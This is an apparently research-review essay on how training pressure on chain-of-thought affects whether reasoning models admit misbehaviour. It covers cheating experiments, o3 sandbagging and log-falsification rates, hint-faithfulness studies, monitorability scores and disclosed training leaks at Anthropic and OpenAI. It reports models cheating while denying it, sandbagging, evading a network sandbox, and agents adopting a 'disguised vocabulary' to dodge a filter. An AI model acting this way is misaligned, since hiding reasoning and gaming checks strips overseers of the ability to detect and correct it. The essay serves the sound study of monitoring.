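They then ran a better test, replacing the banned phrase with a judge. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, read the model's explanations of its commands, but not the commands themselves or the trace, and penalised any explanation that clearly revealed the model was reading the checker's code. Admissions in the trace still declined. On a scale where 1 is an undoubted admission, one commenter estimated a fall from about 0.32 to 0.13. In early traces the model said openly that it had read the code, but in later ones it worked through the puzzle again without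 mentioning this. In most episodes, the model read the code and, in the same turn, claimed in its output that it couldn't see it.

The pass rate was 82.6% with this penalty and 93.8% without it, so some of the decline in admissions might come from less cheating. But most episodes still ended in a successful cheat. In a run four times as long, the admission score in the trace fell to 0.05 and the pass rate was 87%, so the model was still cheating but seldom admitted it.

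The research note proposes two mechanisms. A habit that the shared network learns for the answer may carry over to the trace. The trace also comes before the answer and influences it. If a trace mentions reading the checker, the explanation that follows is more likely to mention it and lose reward. Training then favours traces that don't mention it, even though nobody scored them. In simplified form, the usual update is:

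(task reward − penalty) × (push on trace + push on answer)

A "push" here is the adjustment that makes the tokens in that part of the attempt more probable. Since the penalty multiplies both pushes, it affects the trace too. In a comment, one of the researchers suggested applying the penalty only to the answer:

task reward × push on trace + (task reward − penalty) × push on answer

This would deal with the second mechanism, and using separate networks for the trace and the answer would deal with the first. When the researchers tried separate networks in the detector task, the word sometimes still appeared in the trace, but results varied a lot between runs. This suggests that sharing a network was only part of the cause.

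Commenters pointed out that the cheat was easy, that there was only one task, and that the researchers had designed the reward to cause concealment. A model as small as Qwen3-4B may also barely distinguish its trace from its answer, in which case a larger model should show less spillover. These are good reasons not to assume the effect would be the same size in commercial models. However, the researchers said that both word penalties were the first they tried, so they didn't have to search hard for the effect.

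Developers routinely train assistants to give answers that look helpful and harmless. If that training also affects how commercial models reason, a low admission rate may result from training with a judge that read only the answers.

### Better conduct or silence in o3

The admission rate is hard to interpret even for people with access to the model, as the measurements of o3 show. In its study of metagaming, OpenAI measured how often o3 reasoned about graders or oversight that weren't part of a test's story. Such reasoning differs from an admission of misbehaviour, because a model can think about who is watching and then behave well. But in both cases, a developer might remove the underlying tendency or only stop the model from mentioning it. The study gives rates on three tests for o3 late in capability training and for the released model.

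| Test | Before safety training | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a treatment plant's logs | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Underperforming on purpose (sandbagging) | 23.5% | 54.5% |

In the log test, misaligned actions also fell, from 95.2% of episodes to 0.7%, while traces that discuss oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Better conduct could explain both drops, because a model that no longer tended to falsify logs would have little reason to discuss getting caught. But the model might also have learned to behave well whenever it detected a likely test, and to stop mentioning this in its reasoning. OpenAI's researchers can't yet tell which happened. The remaining misaligned actions are too few to give a reliable rate, so they wouldn't settle the question.

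After safety training, reasoning about oversight barely changed in the coding test and more than doubled in the sandbagging test. If the training had made o3 generally reluctant to write about graders, the rate should have fallen in all three tests. This favours better conduct as the explanation for the drop in the log test, but o3 may still have learned not to write about graders in some situations, for instance if the safety examples resembled the log test more closely than the others.

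In the sandbagging test, misaligned actions also rose over the same period, from 1.7% to 10.8% of samples. Someone who saw only the increased talk in the traces might have thought that the released o3 was more open than its predecessor, without knowing that it also misbehaved about six times as often.

The wording of a test can also affect the result. In the sandbagging test, the prompt says that a score above some threshold will block the model's deployment. OpenAI also ran a version in which a score *below* the threshold would block it, so the model had no reason to underperform. During capability training, reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the first version. An outsider who used only the second would have missed the increase.

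### How often models leave out an influence

Researchers have found an easier way to get a denominator for the admission rate. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and select the cases where the model switches to that answer. They then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Following a hint isn't always misbehaviour, but the test measures something similar to admitting it, which is whether the reasoning discloses what influenced the answer.

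Young ran this test on 12 reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. One hint attributes the answer to a Stanford professor, and another to unauthorised access to the answer key. Excluding a hint that only reordered the options, the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. For each case, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace acknowledged relying on the hint. Young also used a second method, which counted any trace with certain key phrases as acknowledging the hint and sent the rest to three other language models for a majority vote.

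| Model | Acknowledged, by key phrases and a panel | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

The choice of grader changes the ranking. Qwen3.5-27B comes seventh of the 12 models by one method and first by the other. The two methods differ most on the professor hint, where Claude Sonnet 4 found acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases and the other method, which checks for words, found it in 97.3%. Many traces evidently mention the professor without saying that the professor's hint determined the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) warns that word checks can mislead, because a model may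 mention a cue that had no influence on it. It also argues that a trace can be faithful to the model's reasoning without mentioning the hint.

How often a model acknowledges a hint depends as much on the kind of hint as on the model. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases and a claim about their own earlier answer in 35.5%, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4. gpt-oss-120b had one of the highest acknowledgment rates overall, but it acknowledged the claim about its earlier answer just 16.7% of the time. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on logic puzzles in which R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

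Some traces may not mention the hint because the hint didn't cause the switch. Reordering the options, which adds no text to the prompt, produced 186 switches in 5,976 attempts. If about as many of the 650 switches after the claim about an earlier answer were chance, excluding them would raise the acknowledgement rate from 35.5% to about 50%. This correction is probably too large, since some of the 186 switches may reflect a real preference for the first option. The same correction would hardly change the rate for the stolen answer key, which produced 3,232 switches.

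Chen and colleagues had earlier reported much lower rates, of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for R1. Young's rate for R1, 74.8%, is almost 36 points higher than theirs, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the hosted model. Young sent all requests through OpenRouter, which Jozdien found can affect what R1 writes. The difference between the two R1 rates is more than two-thirds of the gap between the highest and lowest rates among Young's models, so outsiders can't safely compare rates from different studies.

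Models also leave influences on their answers out of their reasoning when nobody plants a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that on ordinary questions, models sometimes justify answers that come from a systematic bias, and sometimes hide an illogical step. Reasoning models still did this, but less often than other models.

In Young's study, a keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and zero. If the models' habits in answers had fully carried over to their traces, the two rates should have been much closer. Spillover may still have made these traces less candid, but it can't have removed most of their candour.

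Asking a model about its reasoning afterwards doesn't replace reading the trace. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted text into the traces of three open-weight models, such as an instruction to leave Einstein out of a list of great scientists because the model hates humans. The models usually complied. When the researchers asked why Einstein was missing, the models gave the inserted reason in 1.0% to 17.9% of cases, and otherwise tended to make up a more acceptable one. When the inserted reason was milder, they gave it in 14.2% to 70.9% of cases. These figures measure candour in a later answer, so they are weak evidence of whether a judge read the traces in training.

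### Monitorability scores

OpenAI has tried to build a measure for comparing models fairly. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues give a model's reasoning trace to a second language model, the monitor, and ask it to predict something about the first model's behaviour. The score is the monitor's true positive rate multiplied by its true negative rate, so random guessing scores 0.25. A monitor that catches 90% of cheats and clears 95% of honest episodes scores 0.855, whether the model cheats in 1% of episodes or in half of them.

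According to OpenAI's summary, there are 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some test whether the monitor can spot misbehaviour, such as lying about a failed task. Some use mathematics or physics problems with only a few known solutions and test whether the trace reveals which solution the model used. Others change the prompt and test whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.

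For these last evaluations, Guan and colleagues correct for answers that the model would have given anyway. If a model picks an option 25% of the time without a hint and 85% with one, the hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 points, or 71% of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags 71% of the hinted answers gets full credit for sensitivity, so nobody has to decide which ones the hint caused.

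Most of the models tested scored fairly well. The clearest pattern was that longer reasoning was easier to monitor, so a low score may mean only that the model reasons briefly. Scores were very low on a set of moral anecdotes that tests whether a model sides with the user, which fits Young's finding that models often omit social influences. During two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, scores rose in the early steps and then changed little.

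A score of this kind is still only meaningful if the model misbehaves some of the time. In one of those runs, monitorability on a sandbagging test appeared to fall late in training. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later traced the decline to noise. The model had nearly stopped sandbagging, so most of the supposed cases were ordinary wrong answers, and the monitor was marked down for not identifying them as sandbagging.

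They now split the 30 attempts per question in each condition into two groups. They use one group to check whether the prompt had a clear effect and the other to calculate the score. If fewer than 10% of the questions pass this check, they report no score, which happened on the sandbagging test from about step 600 onwards. An outsider who saw only the original graph could easily have concluded that the model was learning to hide its sandbagging.

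### Whether models can control what they write

Models seem to have little control over what they write in their reasoning, which makes it less likely that a low admission rate is a choice they make during the test. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes over 13,000 tasks in which a model must solve a problem while following a rule about its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The 13 models OpenAI tested followed the rule between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised compliance only slightly.

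So current models probably can't deliberately edit their reasoning much, at least on request. Missing admissions are therefore more likely to come from training, though this doesn't show which part of training. More reinforcement learning reduced the controllability of one small open model's reasoning by a factor of over ten. OpenAI cautions that direct training pressure can make a trace harder to monitor even if the model can't control it. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, for example, training made incriminating traces less likely without the model needing to follow an instruction to hide anything.

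Controllability isn't a good substitute for monitorability either. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the rule the model had to follow and the monitorability evaluation. With only 12 models, a rank correlation weaker than about 0.59 in either direction could plausibly be due to chance.

### Whether any of these measures picks out exposed models

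Guan and colleagues report that their evaluations detect deliberate pressure. Scores fell when they trained models with a reward that directly penalised aspects of the trace. Together with Baker and colleagues' result, this is good evidence that strong exposure can have a measurable effect. In both cases, though, the researchers knew how they had trained the model and had an untreated version for comparison.

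Comparisons between released models are much less helpful. Young concludes that training method and model family predict candour better than size does. But the study groups models by broad training method, such as reinforcement learning or fine-tuning, not by whether a judge read their reasoning. R1, whose reasoning a judge did read on some safety prompts, scored slightly above the 69.7% average. The two OLMo models come from the same developer but differ by 24 points. Differences that large could easily hide any effect of a judge reading the reasoning.

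Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks more suspicious. It had the lowest rate in Chen and colleagues' study and the lowest monitorability among the models that Guan and colleagues compared. We would expect low scores if nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic rewarded reasoning traces directly before the 4.5 generation. But Chen and colleagues compared it with R1, which was also exposed to some extent, and Guan and colleagues, at OpenAI, used GPT-5 as the monitor, which may be better at reading OpenAI models. With only one low-scoring model, we also can't separate the effect of exposure from everything else that Anthropic does differently.

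OpenAI has also looked for an effect within its own training runs. According to Redwood Research, the monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the stages in which judges accidentally saw some of the reasoning. That is evidence against a large loss of monitorability, though Redwood notes the score could stay level even if training removed a rare but important kind of admission. An outsider who saw only these fairly constant scores would not have discovered the accident.

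## Models whose exposure is on record

Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that scoring systems could read some of their models' reasoning in training. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax deliberately let reward judges read their models' reasoning. Outsiders can test the signs of exposure on all these models because the exposure is already known. The test is rough because developers rarely say how much a judge's reading of the reasoning affected the reward, and most of the affected models don't show their raw reasoning.

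### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4

The first admission came in October 2025, in Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through harmful actions of its own, partly because it couldn't carry out a complicated secret plan without giving itself away, often in its reasoning. One of Anthropic's caveats was that the training of Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had applied "some optimization pressure that likely disincentivized these models from revealing harmful information" in their reasoning.

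Anthropic published no figures or description of the mechanism, though it gave more detail to METR, which was reviewing the report. It had no strict policy against such pressure. It said it had moved away from the practice with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, hoping to rely somewhat more on their reasoning as evidence. Redwood Research counts the case as exposure and attributes it to unclear priorities, whereas the later cases were bugs.

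METR's questions seem to have done more to prompt the admission than anyone's reading of traces. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the extent of training pressure on the reasoning among the points on which METR asked for more detail. METR's follow-up questions also helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about how its training methods might make reasoning harder to monitor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw traces had been public for months by then.

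Those traces were readable, so someone who took readability as a sign of pressure would have been right. But the pressure Anthropic describes was against harmful content, and a judge that marks down threats would not necessarily score full sentences above notes.

The evidence on candour is less consistent. Anthropic tested both models on SHADE-Arena, in which a model must finish a harmless main task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. With reasoning switched on, Opus 4 was "completely incapable" of keeping the side task out of its trace, which made it far easier to catch than 3.7 Sonnet. The test measures whether a model can hide something on request, so its results aren't admission rates. Still, Opus 4 revealed the harmful task every time, even though both models had been under pressure not to reveal harmful information.

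METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low, but disputed how much Opus 4's openness on complicated tasks implies. It argued that a model might be able to hide a misaligned goal without writing anything down, especially if training had put pressure on its reasoning. Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would miss, though METR thought this unlikely given what it knew of earlier models. Still, if a model can hide a goal this way, an outsider who sees it describe a twenty-step side task in its trace learns little about whether it would also mention a simple motive.

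### Two errors in the 4.6 generation

Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.5 system card that it still didn't train on the chain of thought. By its own October account, that practice had begun only with Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic then accidentally broke with it twice while training Opus 4.6, the model after Opus 4.5.

The first error affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, most of them near the end of training. Anthropic reported it in the model's system card. Redwood Research thinks Anthropic should have changed its procedures then, and notes that even such a small leak might affect behaviour because it came so late.

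The second error was a technical fault that let reward code see the reasoning in some training environments. Anthropic disclosed it in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April with Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model released only to selected customers. The fault affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, making it at least 800 times as common as the first error. It also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which were already in use. Redwood Research later gave the 8% figure for all three models, but Anthropic's wording applies it only to Mythos Preview.

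Eight percent is an upper limit on exposure to a reward judge. Reward code includes simple programs as well as judges, and a program that checks a number in a spreadsheet will normally give the same score whether or not it receives the reasoning trace. Anthropic says that the code included preference models "in some cases" but doesn't say how many. In those cases, the trace was available to a model that could respond to its wording.

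The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. Ordinary coding wasn't included, so during training a judge couldn't read most of the coding traces, which are where people most often look for cheating.

The leak's uneven spread across areas also makes a test possible. A reader of Redwood's post wondered whether Mythos Preview's control over its reasoning differs between software tasks and the areas where the leak occurred. The same comparison would work for style. If judges made the prose tidier, the same model's traces should be tidier in office work than in coding. A null result would be harder to interpret, because a habit learned in one area can carry over to the others. Anthropic could run this comparison, but outsiders who see only summaries can't.

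Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but it considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. Its test results are mixed. When researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model solved them just as well, which is good evidence that, at least in mathematics, the reasoning contained no private code that a paraphrase would destroy. But on SHADE-Arena, Mythos Preview finished the side task unnoticed in about 3.8% of episodes with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models.

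A more capable model might also improve by that much without any leak. Anthropic expects that training a model directly against a monitor that reads its reasoning would make it unrealistically good at such tests. The 3.8% result is not unrealistically good, so any pressure from the leak seems to have been weak.

Mythos Preview also seems to have suspected tests without writing so in its reasoning. Transformer's news article *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for reading a network's internal state detected this in about 29% of transcripts. We would expect that silence if judges had punished talk of tests, but also if the suspicion was too simple to need working out in words, as METR argued about Opus 4's possible motives.

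Anthropic names two other influences on the reasoning in its risk update. Some of its older fine-tuning transcripts had passed through filters that could read the traces. And early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models with "some incentives to minimize harmful content" in their reasoning. Anthropic calls this the main indirect incentive it knows of. This confirms that models inherit reasoning habits from earlier models, which Greenblatt and nostalgebraist had each used to explain Claude's traces. Even without the 8% leak, Mythos Preview would have learned from traces shaped by older training.

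### What the April disclosure confirms of Schoen's inference

Schoen inferred from Claude's polished prose that some training pressure had affected its reasoning, but the dates don't establish that this was a successful prediction of the April disclosure. Schoen's exchange with nostalgebraist and 1a3orn took place in spring 2026, and part of it discusses the disclosure itself. To count as a prediction about the 4.6 generation, the inference would need a dated statement from before 7 April 2026. A prediction about Claude in general would need one from before the end of October 2025, when anyone could read Anthropic's admission about Opus 4 and 3.7 Sonnet. Without such a statement, the inference is an explanation of facts that were already partly known.

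The disclosure also supports Schoen's conclusion more than it supports any particular cause. Scoring systems read some traces from models with polished prose, but the 4.5 models also wrote readable traces, and Anthropic hasn't reported exposure for those.

Schoen, though, had left open how the pressure arose, and the October admission supports that broader claim better than the April admission does. Anthropic deliberately or carelessly put pressure on the older models' reasoning, and its newer models learned from their transcripts. Outsiders who said that something in Claude's history had shaped its reasoning traces were right, but there is still no direct evidence that a judge has been rewarding the model for good prose.

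Guessing correctly about exposure has also been fairly easy. OpenAI disclosed its own leak soon afterwards, in models from a different family with a different style of reasoning. Someone who guessed "some exposure" for every recent frontier model, without reading any of the models' reasoning, would have been right about both companies.

### Invented jargon in Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's next major model was also exposed, and its published reasoning is among the least readable from any developer. The model has two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general release. In its *System Card* (2026) for both, published on 9 June, Anthropic reported that technical errors had again "led to accidental chain-of-thought supervision", affecting "a small fraction of episodes". It gave no percentage this time and didn't name the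 affected areas, so outsiders can't tell whether the exposure was smaller than Mythos Preview's.

The card describes Mythos 5's reasoning as denser than that of earlier Claude models, with more jargon and clipped sentences, and on rare occasions almost completely illegible. The worst text appeared in training. Anthropic used other Claude models to summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts, and researchers reviewed the summaries and related transcripts. In a few environments with very long episodes, the model invented jargon and used odd punctuation and emojis.

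The printed example comes from a card puzzle near the end of training. Mythos 5 puts hyphens between nearly all its words, mixes card symbols with arrows, and marks dead ends with rows of skulls. It curses in German and calls the jack of diamonds "THE NEW CANCER", and the excerpt ends with a long scream in capital letters. In this training environment, most episodes with long reasoning began in ordinary language and gradually became incomprehensible. Anthropic presents the puzzle as its most extreme case.

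Some of the excerpt is notation that a patient reader could learn. An arrow from the king of clubs to "t2" probably means moving that card to the second column, and "cell" seems to mean a space for holding a card temporarily. Human players use similar notation. But the skulls and the scream don't shorten anything, so a length penalty doesn't explain them well. They look more like a habit that developed because nothing in the reward discouraged it.

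The model usually returned to a more normal style shortly before it called a tool or replied to a person. This may be because judges and users read the replies but mostly don't read the middle of the reasoning, or because the model learned the form of its replies separately, in fine-tuning. Either way, a monitor that samples only the last lines of a trace would miss most of the jargon.

This case fits neither reading of polish well. nostalgebraist had said he would be surprised if Claude ever became as illegible as o3. The card puzzle excerpt is at least as hard to follow as anything published from o3, although he was talking about the models' general style and Anthropic found such passages only rarely. Schoen would expect prose to decay in long episodes that reward only success. It did decay here, but in a model whose developer had exposed some of its reasoning to a reward judge. Anyone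 who took the jargon as proof that no judge had read Mythos 5's traces would have been wrong. Anthropic doesn't say whether the card puzzle was among the affected environments. If it wasn't, the excerpt may show what happens to reasoning in environments where no judge reads it.

Other choices could also have made the prose harder to read. People who tried early versions complained that Mythos 5's ordinary output was dense and hard to follow, so the change wasn't confined to its reasoning. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview compare a draft of the assessment with the company's internal discussions. Mythos Preview listed reasoning legibility among the regressions and noted that staff had expected some of the regressions from decisions made to improve other things, but it didn't specify which ones.

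Mythos 5 was also only sometimes candid in its reasoning. During internal use, it once evaded a block on network access and wrote in its reasoning, "This is working around a network sandbox." But Anthropic's tools for examining its internal state found that it sometimes considered how a grader would judge its work and almost never put this into words. Before its safety training, o3 wrote about oversight in more than half of its traces on some tests. This difference could mean that exposure taught Claude not to mention graders, but spillover and inheritance would explain it equally well, and the two companies measured different things.

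In one incident, several Mythos 5 agents working on mathematics problems in the same workspace began killing each other's processes. Some of them wrongly concluded that a keyword filter was scanning their reasoning and shutting them down, so they decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". They changed their wording within a single task, without being trained to.

That episode is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that models have little control over their reasoning and follow rules about it at most 15.4% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, repeated the evaluation with better-tuned prompts on three difficult sets of questions. Mythos 5 followed the rules 64% of the time, Mythos Preview 78% and Opus 4.8 30%. When an admission is missing from the reasoning of the newest models in that comparison, an outsider can no longer assume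 that training is the cause, because the model may be able to leave it out when it has a reason to.

Mythos Preview, with a known leak of 8%, had the most control of the three. Three models are too few to show that exposure caused this. Anthropic doesn't give the size of Mythos 5's leak, and Opus 4.8 is also less capable than the other two.

The institute, which had access to the full reasoning, expected Mythos 5 to be harder to monitor than other Anthropic models. Anthropic agreed that it was harder to monitor than recent Opus models, but judged it similar to Mythos Preview or slightly easier to monitor. It attributed the difference between the two assessments to the tasks and monitors used. Anthropic also ran part of Guan and colleagues' suite, which checks whether a known route to the solution appears in the trace, and Mythos 5 did about as well as other Claude models. Those questions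 come from mathematics and physics, so good results on them don't rule out strange reasoning on other tasks, such as a trace for a card puzzle filled with skulls.

### OpenAI's accidental grading

When Redwood Research wrote about Anthropic's leaks, it praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. It cited o3's frank traces and said it had heard that some staff were putting a lot of effort into this. Later in 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had been able to read the reasoning of models in training. OpenAI's review doesn't name o3 among the affected models, so Redwood may still be right about o3. But Redwood, a well-informed group that had looked at o3's traces, formed too favourable a view of OpenAI's practice.

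OpenAI found the problem by running a new system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought on its past training runs. Redwood Research reviewed a draft of the disclosure, and OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (OpenAI's term for episodes). It isn't clear whether that is a share of all the model's reinforcement learning or of one portion, and Redwood cautiously assumes the former.

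OpenAI's two main reassurances were that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also reran training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the monitorability score unaffected. It did not rerun training for the reasoning model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood concluded that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing these models.

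The rest of the concern is about rare statements, such as a goal of gaining power that the model mentions in 0.1% of the affected trajectories and the grader marks down each time. The share of all trajectories in which this happens is

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%, or 1.5 in 100,000.

Redwood's review gives the product as 1.5 in 10,000, but the correct figure is 1.5 in 100,000. This makes the scenario less common, but not negligible in a large training run. Redwood guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens, which would be a billion trajectories if each averaged 10,000 tokens. The affected grader would have scored 15 million of them and punished the statement 15,000 times.

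OpenAI's comparison of graders could easily miss this. If a grader that couldn't see the reasoning rescored 10,000 of the affected trajectories, about ten scores would change because of the goal. Redwood considers a 3% rate of ordinary disagreement plausible. At that rate, about 300 scores would differ anyway, give or take 17, so ten more would not stand out.

The monitorability score could also miss it, because a model could stop mentioning a goal of gaining power while describing its cheats, hints and methods as before.

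The rest of training would not necessarily bring the statement back. In the other 98.5% of trajectories, no grader punishes it, but nothing rewards it unless it helps with the task. A small push in one direction can therefore build up over a long run. Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that the leak made these models suppress talk of power-seeking goals, or something similarly worrying.

There are good reasons for such a low number. If the model had mentioned such a goal in 0.1% of its trajectories, the run would have contained about a million mentions, and the people and monitors looking for reward hacking would probably have noticed some. OpenAI staff told Redwood they considered the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning. All but one affected more samples than the accident did in any released model,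 and the pressure did not substantially change the properties the researchers measured. Redwood found this convincing for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but would like to see the same experiments for rare admissions, which might disappear at a different speed.

Even in the bad scenario, Redwood expects the model's reasoning would still reveal most attempts to do serious damage, since such attempts usually take planning. But developers would lose early evidence that the model had the goal. Redwood also thinks spillover and training on older models' outputs may well matter more for monitorability than this leak, and warns activists and staff against focusing too much on the leaks.

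According to Redwood, readers who trust OpenAI enough to assume that the unpublished evidence is favourable will find the case for little harm reasonable, but those who assume that OpenAI chose what to publish in order to reassure people will not.

### Open models, documented and undocumented

Anyone can read the reasoning traces of open-weight models, but records of whether a reward judge read them in training are incomplete. In the clearest case, DeepSeek-R1, a harmlessness judge read the model's reasoning. Outsiders would not have inferred this from its friendly prose, which came from fine-tuning, or from its slightly above-average rate of acknowledging hints.

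MiniMax-M1, an open-weight model from 2025, had much stronger exposure. MiniMax began reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, then gradually added general tasks, which reward models scored and where they could read the reasoning. The reward model gave higher scores to long responses, and M1 learned to exploit this by reasoning longer. MiniMax repeatedly had to detect the problem during training and recalibrate the reward model.

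So the best-documented effect of heavy exposure on a trace is padding, which M1's judge happened to overrate. MiniMax doesn't report that the judge also pushed M1 towards an assistant's courtesy or towards silence about cheating. Another developer's judge might overrate confidence, headings or apologies, so an outsider who doesn't know the judge's biases can't know which trait to look for.

Several other developers leave the question open in their reports:

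- Alibaba removed guesswork, contradictions and incomprehensible text from the reasoning examples it used to start training Qwen3. It ended with reinforcement learning on about 20 kinds of task, including preference training, and doesn't say whether the judges read the reasoning.
- Zhipu AI trained three separate experts for GLM-4.5, one each for reasoning, chat and agent tasks, and then trained a single model on their outputs. The traces may have been under different pressure in each area, and the report doesn't say what that pressure was.
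- Nvidia finished training Llama Nemotron with preference optimisation, again without saying what the reward model could see.
- Moonshot AI penalised length so heavily in Kimi K2 that its reasoning runs to a paragraph at most. It isn't clear whether the AI judge in the final stage read that paragraph.

These gaps matter for comparisons between model families. nostalgebraist counts the readable traces of Qwen, GLM and Kimi as evidence that o3 is the exception. Those traces are evidence that a model can reason readably, but they can't show that it will do so without a judge, because nobody outside the labs knows whether a judge read them during training.

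### Exposure and signs side by side

A fair test also needs models with no known exposure. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Meta's Code World Model qualify because programs scored all of their reinforcement learning. Anthropic's statement is the only evidence that Claude's 4.5 generation qualifies, and that generation's reasoning traces derive from older models that were under pressure from a reward judge. o3 has no reported exposure, but OpenAI fine-tuned its reasoning for safety.

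In the table, the readability of a model's reasoning doesn't consistently match whether a reward judge read it in training. R1-Zero and o3 fit the pattern of exposed models writing readable prose and the others writing rough prose, but Mythos 5 and the 4.5 models don't. Candour is harder to compare because researchers have rarely given two of these models the same test.

The disclosures date from 2025 and the first part of 2026, so they don't establish whether a reward judge read the reasoning of later models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, during training. None of them covers Google's Gemini.

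| Model | Exposure on record | Prose of the trace | Candour of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Pressure against harmful content, amount undisclosed | Readable, shown raw | Often omitted hints, and hid a side task better than Opus 4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | The same | Readable, mostly shown raw | Couldn't keep a side task out of its reasoning |
| Claude 4.5 models | None reported | Readable | No comparable figure |
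| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Same error as Mythos Preview, share not stated separately. Opus 4.6 also had a leak below 0.01%. | Natural, but users see summaries | No comparable figure |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% of episodes, with preference models in some cases | No hidden code found in mathematics | Often suspected a test without writing so |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "A small fraction of episodes" | Dense, with jargon and rare illegible passages | Admitted some workarounds, almost never mentioned graders |
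| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of trajectories | Hidden from outsiders | Monitorability score steady |
| DeepSeek-R1 | By design, on safety prompts late in training | Conversational, from fine-tuning | Slightly above average at acknowledging hints |
| MiniMax-M1 | By design and heavy | Grew longer to please the judge | No comparable figure |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | None, programs only | Mixed languages, hard to read | No comparable figure |
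| Code World Model | None, programs only | Gibberish until Meta filtered it | No comparable figure |
| o3 | None reported, but fine-tuned for safety | Clipped, odd words, loops | Often wrote about oversight, depending on the test |

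## How far the signs should move an outsider's estimate

Readable prose can't settle whether a judge read a model's reasoning, but it could still shift the odds. How far depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a sign appears in exposed models than in unexposed ones:

likelihood ratio = share of exposed models with the sign ÷ share of unexposed models with the sign

An outsider starts with some odds of exposure, called the prior odds, and multiplies them by this ratio to get the posterior odds:

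posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of 3 to 1 are the same as a probability of 75%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

Nobody has measured these ratios, so the percentages here are illustrative. Suppose 60% of exposed models and 30% of unexposed ones write polished prose, a ratio of 2. Starting from even odds, polished prose raises the odds to 2 to 1, or a 67% chance that the model was exposed. Suppose also that 78% of exposed models and 60% of unexposed ones keep to a single language, a ratio of 1.3. If the two signs are independent, finding both raises the odds to 2.6 to 1, or 72%. Rough prose has a ratio of 40 ÷ 70, or 0.57, which lowers the chance from 50% to 36%.

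An outsider's starting estimate matters more than either sign. After seeing the same two signs, someone who starts with a 10% estimate that a judge read the reasoning ends at 22%, and someone who starts at 90% ends at 96%. For a recent model from OpenAI or Anthropic, an outsider has good reason to start well above 10%, because both companies have found that reasoning leaked to reward judges in their own training.

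### When two signs count as one

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if polished models are no more likely than others to keep to one language, both among exposed models and among unexposed ones. Fine-tuning can easily break this condition. For instance, DeepSeek prepared R1's training examples in a way that encouraged both polish and a single language.

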